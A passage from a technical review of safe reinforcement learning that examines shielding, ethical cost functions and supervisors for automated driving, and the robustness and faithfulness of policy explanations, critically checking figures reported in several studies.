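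This shield has no formal guarantee, because its decisions depend on an estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that blocking every action above a predicted limit is sensitive to errors in the critic. It recommends making such actions less likely instead, but the agent can still choose one that the critic rates as too costly.

Shefin and colleagues measured faithfulness more directly than most researchers. They ran five versions of the agent for about 2,000 steps each and checked how well the graph matched them. The graph correctly predicted 63.4 per cent of the unprotected agent's actions, but only 42.8 per cent when that agent was under attack. For the three protected agents, which are the ones engineers would want to deploy, it predicted only 32 to 34 per cent. The error in the risk estimates ranged from 33.2 to 62.8 per cent across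 the five versions, so the paper's claim of less than 33.5 per cent holds for only one of them.

### What 270 participants understood

Shefin and colleagues also tested their explanations on 270 students and online participants, divided among nine combinations of explanation and protection method. After watching videos of the agent, participants had to say what it would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

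| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated return and risk only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| CAPS graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL (graph with estimates) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The paper concludes that the combined explanation works best, but for unprotected agents, xSRL did no better than the CAPS graph. For protected agents, it led by 3.7 percentage points, or about 10 answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. The evidence that a graph helps more than numbers alone is stronger, at least for unprotected agents.

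One figure in the breakdown by protection method also looks wrong. The paper gives 40.2 per cent for the CAPS graph with RRL-MF, one of the other protection methods, but the figure would have to be about 68 per cent to produce the paper's average of 73.7 per cent. If 40.2 is right, the average should be 64.5 per cent, and xSRL's lead would be much larger.

Participants also had to identify the safer of two agents. With AdvExRL, 83 per cent chose correctly using the CAPS graph and 70 per cent using xSRL. Averaged over the three methods, the figures were 84 per cent for CAPS and 81 per cent for xSRL, so adding risk estimates did not help people recognise the safer agent. The videos may have influenced these answers too, because they showed an unprotected agent failing under attack and a protected one succeeding.

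With xSRL, participants answered 81.1 and 78.9 per cent of questions correctly for the two agents with a separate safety policy, and 72.2 per cent for the agent trained on task and safety together. A separate safety component may be easier to explain, although the three agents also differed in other ways.

### Choices among permitted actions

Neither method fully explains why the agent chose one permitted action over another. On an empty stretch of road, a shield permits every action and the network chooses among them, so the shield's trees can't explain why the car accelerated or changed lane. If the shield permits only braking, the network's output doesn't affect the action, so a saliency map of the network wouldn't explain why the car braked.

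xSRL goes a little further. It shows the expected return alongside the risk, and for agents with a separate safety policy it labels each action in the graph as a task decision or a safety decision. The label depends on which policy chose most of the actions in that group of states. It therefore identifies the component that usually acted, but not the inputs that led to the action.

### Whether the world model is right

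Rieder and colleagues' trees are exact only for the world model. In the hardest highway case, the car crashed a few times during training even though the shield allowed no risk, because the model did not match the simulator exactly. Before such a crash, the second tree would have listed the car's action as permitted. Engineers would have to compare the model's predictions with what the car recorded to find the mistake.

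*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving the shield a range for each transition probability. The shield then permits only behaviour that stays within the risk limit for the worst values in the range. Suppose engineers see 50 slips in 1,000 moves on the frozen lake. Their best estimate of the slip probability is 0.05, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.036 to 0.064. At 0.064, the probabilities of the traces for moving north would add up to about 0.10 instead of 0.08.

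In their experiments, shields based only on best estimates sometimes violated the safety limit, while the robust shields respected it. With little data, the ranges are wide and the robust shield blocks more actions, so the agent gets a lower return. The return recovers as more data narrows the ranges, so part of the loss comes from missing knowledge rather than from the safety requirement. An execution tree for such a shield would have to use the worst-case probabilities, so an operator could not read them as the most likely ones.

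The data has to come from earlier runs or a simulator. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead updates the shield while the agent learns, and reports a trade-off between safety and exploration. If the shield blocks an action because its risk is uncertain, the agent collects no data that could show the action is safe.

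## Ethical layers in automated driving

A shield limits the probability of harm, but usually not how the risk is divided among road users. When a car must pass between a cyclist and an oncoming van, two paths can carry the same total risk but divide it differently. A shield that only caps the probability of a collision would permit both. Engineers build ethical layers to guide this kind of choice.

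Researchers have tried three designs for adding ethics to automated driving. The first includes moral costs in the training constraint, and a person can read the formula for the cost. The second trains the agent on people's preferences between actions, which leaves little for a person to inspect without further experiments. In the third, a supervisor checks the car's plans against explicit rules or reasons while it drives, and a person can see which rule or reason a plan failed.

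### A price on everyone's risk

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes EthicAR, a driving agent built around a moral cost. The cost starts from the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, $R = P \times H$. To get $P$, a program predicts where everyone will be and checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap. If they would, it converts the distance between them into a probability, allowing for uncertainty in the prediction. Otherwise the risk is zero, even if the car is predicted to miss a cyclist by only ten centimetres.

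Harm depends on $\Delta v$, each party's share of the impact speed:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,4.457-0.177\,\Delta v-c}}$$

The constant $c$ is 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for an impact from behind. The lighter party gets the larger share of the impact speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from the side at a relative speed of 15 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg, the cyclist's harm is 0.15 and the car's is 0.017. The formula does not account for bodywork or airbags, so it gives a cyclist and a driver with the same $\Delta v$ the same harm.

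Three terms then turn the risks and harms into one cost:

$$J = w_B\,\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i R_i}_{\text{average risk}} \;+\; w_E\,\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|}_{\text{inequality}} \;+\; w_M\,\underbrace{\big(\max_i H_i\big)^{g}}_{\text{worst harm}}$$

The first term penalises risk whoever bears it. The second penalises differences in risk between road users. The third depends only on the severity of the worst possible injury, not its likelihood. Its exponent $g$ is at least 1, and a larger value shrinks mild harms more than serious ones.

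Suppose a car can choose among three plans that affect three road users, and a collision would harm each of them equally. The worst-harm term is then the same for every plan, so we can leave it out.

| Plan | Risk to each road user | Average risk | Average gap between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

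With $w_B = 1$, plan A has a cost of $0.04 + 0.04\,w_E$ and plan B has a cost of 0.05. Plan B therefore has the lower cost once the equality weight exceeds 0.25, although its total risk is 0.15 instead of 0.12. Someone who wants as few injuries as possible would choose A, while someone who thinks nobody should bear four times another person's risk would choose B.

Plan C shows a problem with the equality term that philosophers call levelling down. The plan is worse than A for two people and better for nobody, yet it has a lower cost than A once $w_E$ exceeds 1. Li and Okhrin give all three terms the same weight, 3.33, at which A and C have equal costs. Plan B has a lower cost than both, but such a plan won't always be available.

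An engineer can work this out from the formula but not from watching the car. If we assume that the car minimises the cost, its choice of B over A shows only that the equality weight is above 0.25. Weights of 0.3 and 30 would produce the same choice. Observing the car in other situations would narrow the range, but a network only approximates the cost it was trained on, so a surprising choice could reflect an unusual weight or a mistake. The designers' choice of weights is a moral decision, and other people can discuss it only if the designers publish the weights.

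### What the Lagrange multiplier means

The weights set how much each moral term counts relative to the others. A limit on the cost determines how much the moral terms count against speed and progress. EthicAR's training enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight $\lambda$ from the crossing example.

The designers make their moral choice when they set the limit, and $\lambda$ does not measure the value they place on other people's safety. At the crossing, $\lambda$ settled at 200 points per conflict for a limit of 0.02. It would have settled there for any limit between 0.01 and 0.03, because 200 points was the return lost for each conflict avoided by stopping, which is a property of the crossing.

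*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) adds that the multiplier method shares the limitations of a weighted sum. Suppose three policies break 3, 2 and 1 moral rules per trip and earn returns of 10, 7 and 6. The first policy scores highest if the penalty per violation is below 2 points, and the third does if it is above 2. No penalty makes the middle policy the best. Choosing the first or third policy at random for each trip, with equal probability, averages two violations and a return of 8, which looks better than the middle policy's 7. But half of those trips involve three violations, so anyone who considers three unacceptable on any trip should prefer the middle policy, which the method can't find.

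### EthicAR on recorded traffic

EthicAR chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a time of up to two seconds to reach them, and conventional controllers steer and brake. Its network has a memory of earlier steps, which helps it predict how other road users will move. Because the moral cost is close to zero at almost every step, training replays the steps where the agent's estimates of reward or cost were most wrong.

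Li and Okhrin trained the agent in a simulator on 1,300 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from six American cities, and tested it on 75 others. They assumed that perception was reliable. They also trained agents with a "selfish" cost, which counts only the risk to the car itself, and one with no cost at all. The averages for the tightest cost limit, 0.6, were:

| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
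|---|---|---|
| No cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| EthicAR, selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, ethical cost | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Ethical cost, without prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Ethical cost, without memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from the reward, without a limit | 0.158 | 0.045 |

The selfish cost alone accounted for most of the improvement. It cut the risk to others by three quarters, presumably because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting people. Switching to the ethical cost lowered the risk by a further 0.028, which is small compared with the spread of the results (0.071 ± 0.074).

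Li and Okhrin conclude that considering others also makes the car itself safer. This holds for two of their three cost limits. At the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish agent had a lower risk to itself (0.025) than the agent that considered others (0.031).

The ablations, which removed one component at a time, show how much the effect of an ethical cost depends on ordinary engineering. The risk to others more than doubled without prioritised replay and tripled without memory. The agent without memory was more dangerous to others with the ethical cost than with the selfish one (0.213 against 0.158), the opposite of what the cost formula alone would suggest.

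None of these comparisons varies the three moral weights, so they can't show whether the equality term made the risks more equal. The designers also made moral choices outside the cost. They describe the cost as treating all road users equally, but the reward for driving deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

Safety seems to have reduced the agent's performance only slightly. All the agents reached a similar reward in training, and Li and Okhrin report 25 to 45 per cent fewer conflicts at matched task success, across two benchmarks and five random seeds. In one test scene, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road full of oncoming traffic. The agent without a cost overtook through an uncomfortably narrow gap, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist.

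### Two raters and the Ethical Decision Head

Choosing weights by hand is hard to defend, so some researchers try to learn moral preferences from people. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a component that takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It can keep the car on course, swerve left or swerve right. People compared pairs of simulated outcomes and picked the more ethical one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices:

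$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for the two outcomes. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. The policy then trains on a reward that is 70 per cent learned score and 30 per cent fixed safety rules.

The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios and labelled each with the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians, which they call the utilitarian label. The agent trained with human feedback matched this label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). The agent never swerved left, although this was the utilitarian action in half of all 200 scenarios, so a car that always swerved left would have matched 50 per cent of the labels.

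Without human feedback, the agent trained directly on a reward from the environment and reached 90.3 per cent, which shows that the network can learn the utilitarian rule when the reward expresses it. That figure is the peak of a training curve, not a score on the 40 test scenarios, where 36 matches would be 90 per cent and 37 would be 92.5. The difference between 42.5 and 90.3 per cent is therefore not an exact measure of the effect of human feedback.

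Mbrice and colleagues give two explanations for the low score. They argue that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to actively redirecting harm, and that the agent learned this preference faithfully. They also write that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' choices. The first explanation implies that the agent's behaviour reflects real values that differ from utilitarianism, while the second implies that it reflects nobody's values. Testing the reward model on choices left out of its training data would help decide between them, but the paper reports no such test.

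Only two people supplied the preferences, both from a college population and without training in ethics. Even if both preferred inaction and were a random sample, the share of people who prefer inaction could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 100 per cent. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply to this pair of raters. The study shows that an agent trained on people's choices can depart from a moral theory its designers had in mind, but it cannot establish what people in general want a car to do.

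Mbrice and colleagues also tested a "Kantian" rule that always requires the car to stay on course. The agent learned it reliably, but the right answer was the same in every scenario, so they use this result only to check that training works.

### Reading a learned preference

A reward model is itself a network, so nobody can identify a moral principle by inspecting it directly. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) therefore trained a very small one, with about 104,000 parameters. The data came from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. The model correctly predicted 77 per cent of the choices in scenarios outside its training data.

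To find out what the model had learned, the researchers generated 20,000 scenarios and estimated how the presence of each kind of person changed the predicted choice, holding group sizes constant. A pregnant woman raised the probability of sparing her group by 12 percentage points and a girl by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4. Engineers who train a system on survey answers could introduce a penalty for homelessness without noticing, even though few would write one into a cost function.

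Attempts to locate such preferences inside the network were less successful. Goel and colleagues found 45 neurons whose activity closely tracked the model's overall moral score. Removing them only lowered agreement with that score from 92.1 to 90.8 per cent, so most of the decision did not depend on them. Changing the people in the scenario was more informative, and it also works on models too large to inspect.

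### Five moral views from one language model

Even with good data, people and ethical theories differ on what is right. *AMULED* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2026) addresses this moral uncertainty by applying several theories at once. The system starts with an agent trained on an ordinary task, then uses a language model to score each available action from five perspectives: consequences, duties, virtue, care and social justice. The combined scores become the reward for a second round of training, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

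AMULED combines the scores with a method designed for sensors. It gives less weight to perspectives that disagree with the rest, then applies Dempster's rule, which in this case multiplies the beliefs and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose all five perspectives give braking a belief of 0.6 and holding speed 0.4. An average would leave braking at 0.6, but Dempster's rule raises it to 0.88. This increase makes sense for five independent sensors, because their agreement is evidence that they are right, but it is harder to justify for five moral theories when the same language model produces all their scores.

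Dubey and colleagues tested the system on a toy road with five lanes, where the agent should avoid other cars, change lanes rarely and rescue elderly people by driving through their positions. The averages per run were:

| Training signal | Collisions | Lane changes | People rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| Hand-written moral reward | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 |
| Simulated "human" feedback | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 |
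| AMULED | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |
| Plain average of the five scores | 2.0 | 33.6 | 12.2 |

AMULED more than doubled rescues but also doubled collisions. The second round of training drops the original reward, so only the language model's advice and the penalty for straying discourage crashes. The plain average did about as well on collisions and rescues, with no significant difference, and needed far fewer lane changes. The "human" feedback came from a program that followed ethical rules, so AMULED's lead over it doesn't show that a language model gives better moral advice than people.

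The choice of language model mattered more than the method of combining scores. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024. With the even smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the agent had 16.1 collisions per run. A person can read the five scores for any action and see where the perspectives differ, but the scores only shaped the training, and the policy does not use them when driving.

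### Supervising a plan with human reasons

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor that operates while the car drives. In its scenario, a car follows a slow cyclist on a narrow road and can overtake only by crossing the centre line. The policymaker, the cyclist and the driver each have a score between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score falls when the car leaves its lane. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and again when it has spent more than 5 seconds that close. The driver's score falls once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

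Each score decays as $e^{-0.2x}$, where $x$ is the number of metres or seconds beyond the limit. The supervisor triggers replanning when any score drops below 0.7, which happens when $x$ reaches about 1.8, for example 1.8 metres across the centre line.

In simulation without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal after 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds. The planner then relaxed its rule against crossing the line, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and the cyclist's scores dipped during the manoeuvre and recovered afterwards. A reader can see from the scores that the driver's impatience triggered the overtaking and that the cyclist was among those it disadvantaged.

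Readable formulas also let people find mistakes. Here, the driver's score measures time spent close to the cyclist rather than delay. A car that stays 13 metres behind the cyclist therefore scores 1 with all three stakeholders, however long it follows, even though the driver arrives just as late as when following more closely.

EthicAR's designers praised their car for staying behind a cyclist, while Suryana and colleagues present overtaking one as the improvement. EthicAR's road, unlike theirs, had dense oncoming traffic. But their framework does not include oncoming drivers among its three stakeholders, so its scores alone would not stop the car from overtaking into traffic. The planner's ordinary collision avoidance has to prevent that. Suryana and colleagues point out that the supervisor only signals a problem and does not decide between conflicting reasons. Their evidence comes from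 one simulated scenario with a conventional planner, so it does not show how the framework would work with a reinforcement learning policy.

### Supervising actions with rules

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a supervisor, first introduced by Neufeld and colleagues in 2021, that works with a reinforcement learning agent. At each step, the supervisor translates the agent's observations into logical facts and adds two kinds of norms. Constitutive norms define what counts as what, for example that a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Regulative norms state duties and prohibitions, for example that the car must yield to pedestrians. A theorem prover then works out which actions comply, and the supervisor removes the others.

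The logic is defeasible, so a stronger rule can override a weaker one. For example, a permission to go around someone lying in the road might override a ban on crossing the centre line. A reader can follow the derivation from facts to verdict, much as with the shield's decision trees. However, if the camera misidentifies the person in the road as a plastic bag, the verdict will be wrong even though the derivation is valid.

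Checking one step at a time is also not enough. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an action can be legal now but make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car may enter a junction on a green light, get stuck behind a queue and block the pedestrian crossing. A shield with a long enough horizon would catch this, but it needs a world model that predicts the queue.

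Writing the rules is also difficult. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), an agent learns them from a moral judge's feedback on individual cases. The agent builds a theory of which reasons apply and which take priority, and a shield enforces it. Like the Ethical Decision Head, this design learns from people, but it produces rules that a person can read.

### Justification and cause

Critics can object that an ethical layer justifies what the car did without explaining why the car did it. If a car brakes for a shadow while a pedestrian happens to stand nearby, a normative supervisor would correctly report that braking complied with the duty to yield, even though that duty had no influence on the network.

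The objection holds in this case, but not for every decision. If the policy proposed to hold its speed and the supervisor blocked it, the car did slow down because of the duty to yield. To tell the cases apart, engineers need a log of both the action the policy proposed and the one the car took. They can also rerun the scene with the supervisor switched off. Suryana and colleagues in effect did this, and the unsupervised car never overtook, so we know the supervisor caused the overtaking.

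The objection is stronger against layers that act only during training. EthicAR's patience behind the cyclist may have come largely from self-protection, since a car trained to protect only itself also put others at much less risk. Concern for other people's risk would be a good justification for that patience, but it may not be the main cause. AMULED's other test gives a clearer example. A robot was supposed to fetch milk without waking sleeping babies. The language model sometimes noted that a baby was sleeping to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then chose to go right anyway because the milk was in that direction.

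A justification is still useful after an accident, because investigators want to know whether the action was permissible, and the answer does not depend on what happened inside the network. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that an action is justified if the agent acts on sound moral reasons, provided that it considers the relevant reasons and ranks them plausibly. People can also correct a bad ranking through feedback. In the paper's example, an agent ranks not pushing anyone off a bridge above rescuing a drowning person. Correcting this ranking also tests whether it guides the agent's actions, since it does not if the agent still leaves the person in the water.

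## Robustness of actions and of explanations

EthicAR assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly, and a supervisor can enforce a duty to yield only if the pedestrian has been detected. Rain on the lens can cause perception errors, and a wet road can change how the car responds to its brakes. Either problem can lead to a dangerous action. A disturbance can also change the explanation for an action without changing the action itself.

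### Two worst cases

Suppose an adversary can alter what the policy sees, within a bound. Let $B(s)$ be the set of readings it may show when the true state is $s$, such as all readings in which no input is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The adversary $\nu$ picks one of them, the policy acts on it, and the world moves on from the true state. With $V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$ for the resulting expected return, the problem is

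$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\quad\text{such that}\quad \nu(s)\in B(s)\ \text{for every } s$$

Zhang and colleagues introduced this problem in 2020 and showed that there may be no policy that is best in every state. The states used to explain VIPER's weights are an example. On a clear road, holding speed is worth 10 points and braking 9. With a child in the road, holding speed is worth −294 and braking 6. If the adversary can make each state look like the other, always holding speed is best on the clear road and always braking is best with the child. Protecting the child therefore means losing a point on every clear road, which better training can't recover.

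Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, study a milder version, in which no permitted disturbance changes the best action. The ordinary optimal policy is therefore also the best robust policy, so in principle a policy can be made robust without reducing its ordinary performance.

In the second problem, the readings are correct but the dynamics may be any in a set $U$. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an agent that evaluates the worst case at every state:

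$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in U}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², but 24 metres at 4 m/s². If $U$ covers both, the car has to start braking 24 metres before the stopping point, even on a dry road where 12 metres would be enough. The formula also lets the dynamics change at every step. Real roads don't alternate between wet and dry every second, so the resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary.

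### What robust training costs

Engineers can make a policy more robust to disturbed readings by training it on corrupted inputs or by penalising it for changing its action when the input changes slightly. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), Zhang and colleagues gave the penalty a theoretical basis by proving that the consistency of the policy's actions limits the return lost to disturbed readings. Policies trained this way still failed against stronger attacks, so later methods trained the policy in alternation with a learned adversary.

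Engineers often vary the robot's weight or the ground's friction during training to prepare it for changed dynamics. According to *RAISE* (2026), a study in the journal *Electronics*, this improves general performance but does not explicitly target the worst case. Engineers can target it by training a second agent to push the robot or alter its actions in the most harmful way. This adversary's strength is hard to set. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), disturbances compound over a run, so a strong adversary can make the task impossible to learn, while a weak one teaches the agent little.

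Li and colleagues measured how much robustness to disturbed readings lowers the return on four simulated robots. The first number in each cell is the return without disturbance, and the second is the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Plain robust training | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
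| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Plain robust training, which always uses the most harmful adversary it can find, reduced the return without disturbances by 32 to 72 per cent. BAR-PPO, the new method, lost only 4 per cent on HalfCheetah and 7 per cent on Ant, and did better than ordinary training on the other two tasks. Most of the loss therefore came from the training method and not from robustness itself.

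Li and colleagues explain that the strongest adversary creates many mediocre policies that no small change can improve, and training gets stuck in them. In a toy problem, training got stuck from about a third of the starting policies. BAR-PPO instead trains against the adversary that changes the policy's action probabilities most, and mixes in ordinary training.

BAR-PPO's policies are still vulnerable, and the worst attack reduced their return by 34 to 64 per cent. A seventh attack might do more damage, because testing attacks can only show that the worst case is at least this bad. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead gives a return that the policy is guaranteed to reach.

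A real car faces disturbances to its readings and its dynamics at once. In *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Huang and Lv (2023) trained a driving agent against an adversary that disturbed both, each within its own bound. They added a safety mask, a shield that blocks actions when other vehicles are closer than a minimum distance, and report far fewer collisions in simulation and tests with a real vehicle.

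Because the mask's rules are readable, we can spot a problem in them. The mask blocks acceleration when the car in front is too close and braking when the car behind is too close. If vehicles are too close on every side, the only action left is to carry on as before, even if the car in front is stopping. The mask also needs accurate distances, so corrupted readings could cause errors in both the mask and the policy.

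### When the action holds and the explanation fails

Suppose a car brakes when $\max(x_1,x_2)$ exceeds 1, where $x_1$ is the danger from a pedestrian and $x_2$ is the danger from a cyclist. An explanation based on the gradient of this maximum attributes the braking entirely to the larger input.

| Pedestrian, cyclist | Does the car brake? | Input that the gradient credits |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00, 1.99 | yes | pedestrian |
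| 2.00, 2.01 | yes | cyclist |
| 1.005, 0 | yes | pedestrian |
| 0.995, 0 | no | pedestrian |

In the first pair of rows, a change of 0.02 moves all the credit from the pedestrian to the cyclist, although the car is far from the point where it would stop braking. In the second pair, a change of 0.01 stops the braking without changing the explanation. A test of the car's actions would miss the first problem, and a test of the explanation's stability would miss the second.

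Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero have the same problem. They give the pedestrian a score of 2.00 and the cyclist 0 in the first row, then 0 and 2.01 in the second. Shapley values hardly change, from 1.005 and 0.995 to 1.00 and 1.01, because they also account for the effect of each danger alone. The gradient still correctly shows which input would change the score if it moved slightly, and that input does switch between the rows. An engineer who wants to know why the car is braking should prefer the Shapley values here, since either danger alone would be enough to make it brake.

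We could also smooth the policy itself by replacing the maximum with $0.1\ln(e^{10x_1}+e^{10x_2})$. The gradient then splits the credit 52 to 48 in the first row and 48 to 52 in the second. But the car now also brakes when both dangers are at 0.95, which it didn't do under the original policy. The more stable explanation therefore comes from a slightly different policy, which may make the car safer or may only make it slower.

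Real networks show the same instability. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) shows that changes to an image too small for people to see can make a network's gradient maps look quite different. The networks tested were image classifiers, not controllers.

### Explaining what a robust policy guards against

A robust policy may take a detour to guard against a disturbance that never comes. An explanation that leaves out the disturbance can make the detour look like a mistake. RAISE therefore includes the worst-case disturbance in the explanation.

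In RAISE's setting, the adversary interferes with the action. If the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $d$, the robot carries out

$$m(a,d)=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,d$$

with $\alpha=0.1$ in the experiments. The method combines this with reward decomposition, which splits the action value into named parts. It trains a separate network to estimate each part $Q_c$, while the agent maximises their sum and the adversary minimises it. The paper proves that, in a finite problem, the sum converges to the same values as robust training without the split, so the explanation costs no return in theory. It does cost computing time. For Hopper, going from one reward part to three increased training time by 54 per cent.

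To explain why the agent chose $a$ and not $b$, RAISE compares the two actions under the same disturbance:

$$\Delta_c=\frac{Q_c(s,m(a,d))-Q_c(s,m(b,d))}{\sum_k\big|Q_k(s,m(a,d))-Q_k(s,m(b,d))\big|}$$

A positive $\Delta_c$ means that $a$ is better for part $c$. The explanation is the smallest set of positive parts that outweighs all the negative ones. If the negative parts outweigh the positive ones, the explanation is "none".

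In Cliffworld, an agent must reach a goal between two cliffs. It loses 150 points for falling, gains 20 for reaching the goal, and is also penalized at each step for its distance from the goal. The ordinary policy moved along the cliff edge, while the robust one stayed farther away. At the start, $\Delta$ was 0.92 for the cliff, so RAISE gave safety as the reason for the detour.

The paper then recalculated the explanations at five states without the disturbance, and three of them changed. In one, the main reason switched from the goal to the cliff. In the other two, both near the goal, every part favoured the ordinary policy's action, so the explanation gave no reason for the robust one. This comparison removes the disturbance only from the current action, because the networks had learned their values with an adversary present in all later steps. The two explanations that gave no reason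 may also be correct for the undisturbed case, since the robust action may well be worse without a disturbance.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, had to move forward with twice its normal mass. The ordinary policy fell and the robust one stayed upright. Just before the fall, $\Delta$ averaged 0.78 for staying upright, −0.04 for energy use and almost zero for speed. The paper describes this as giving up energy efficiency to survive, but the energy figure varied by ±0.25 across only five runs, so the evidence for this is weak. The networks had also learned their values at the normal mass, so the explanation describes how the agent guards against disturbed actions, not how it copes with the extra weight.

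Some of the explanations are hard to check. In a state close to the cliff, RAISE named the goal as the reason. The paper suggests that this explanation could be an error in an unfamiliar state, or it could be correct because the worst-case disturbance was keeping the agent from reaching the goal. Atrey and colleagues similarly found that explanations drawn from saliency maps were often unfalsifiable.

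A test with forced actions was more informative. The researchers made the agent move towards or away from the cliff when it was directly above it, and excluded states that had no explanation. The cliff was the main reason in 61.9 per cent of states when the agent moved towards it, and in 16.7 per cent when it moved away.

In Cliffworld, RAISE returned "none" in 35 to 45 per cent of the states that the robust agent visited. In 70 to 85 per cent of these cases the two actions had almost the same value, and saying nothing was reasonable. The paper attributes the rest to estimation errors and unfamiliar states, but the formula itself can also cause them, because it uses the disturbance that is worst for $a$ and not the one that is worst for $b$:

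| Action | Value if pushed backwards | Value if pushed towards the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | −1 | 0 |
| Along the edge | 5 | −150 |

A robust agent chooses the detour because its worst-case value is −1, compared with −150 for the route along the edge. The worst push for the detour is backwards, and under that push the route along the edge looks better, so RAISE would return "none" even with perfect estimates. Showing each action's own worst case would fix this, but the explanation would then have to describe two disturbances.

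### Adversarial explanations

*Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) used one training method for both robustness and explainability in reinforcement learning. It adapted adversarial explanations, which Woods and two other researchers had introduced for image classifiers in 2019. The paper predates RAISE, which reports no known earlier research combining robust reinforcement learning with explainability.

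An adversarial explanation is a counterfactual designed to avoid changes that look like noise. Woods and colleagues generate these by penalising the network's gradients during training, so that tiny changes to the input have less effect on the output. The search for a counterfactual therefore requires larger changes, which are more likely to be recognisable to a person.

One test used Beamrider, an Atari game in which a ship dodges obstacles. In one scene, an obstacle approached from the left and the agent gave moving right a probability of 97 per cent. The search removed the obstacle to make the agent prefer left, and added obstacles in front of the ship to make it prefer right even more strongly. Both changes suggest that the agent was responding to obstacles.

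In another scene, the agent already preferred left with a probability of 99.9 per cent. A search for changes that would strengthen this preference altered the sector number on the display. Woods and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the preference had little room to increase. The agent may also have learned to use the number, which someone who only watched it dodge obstacles would not suspect.

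The penalised network scored 9,135 points per game, 1.5 per cent less than the original's 9,274. An attacker would need a disturbance 1.81 times as large to cause the same change in its policy. For this game, the same penalty made the agent more robust and its counterfactuals more meaningful, with very little loss in score. However, the evidence for the explanations consists of a few selected scenes, and Woods and colleagues left trials with people to future work. RAISE did not settle the question either, because it explains disturbed actions, not altered images, and did not test its explanations on users.

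The search for an adversarial explanation also finds inputs that change the agent's decision, which is useful to an attacker. Cheng and colleagues note that explanations in general can help attackers choose when or where to interfere, as well as help engineers find and repair weak points. In the work they review, more faithful explanations made attacks more effective, so withholding detailed explanations from the public may sometimes be justified. But this would leave the agent's weaknesses in place and make them harder for outsiders to report.

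### Does robust training make policies easier to interpret?

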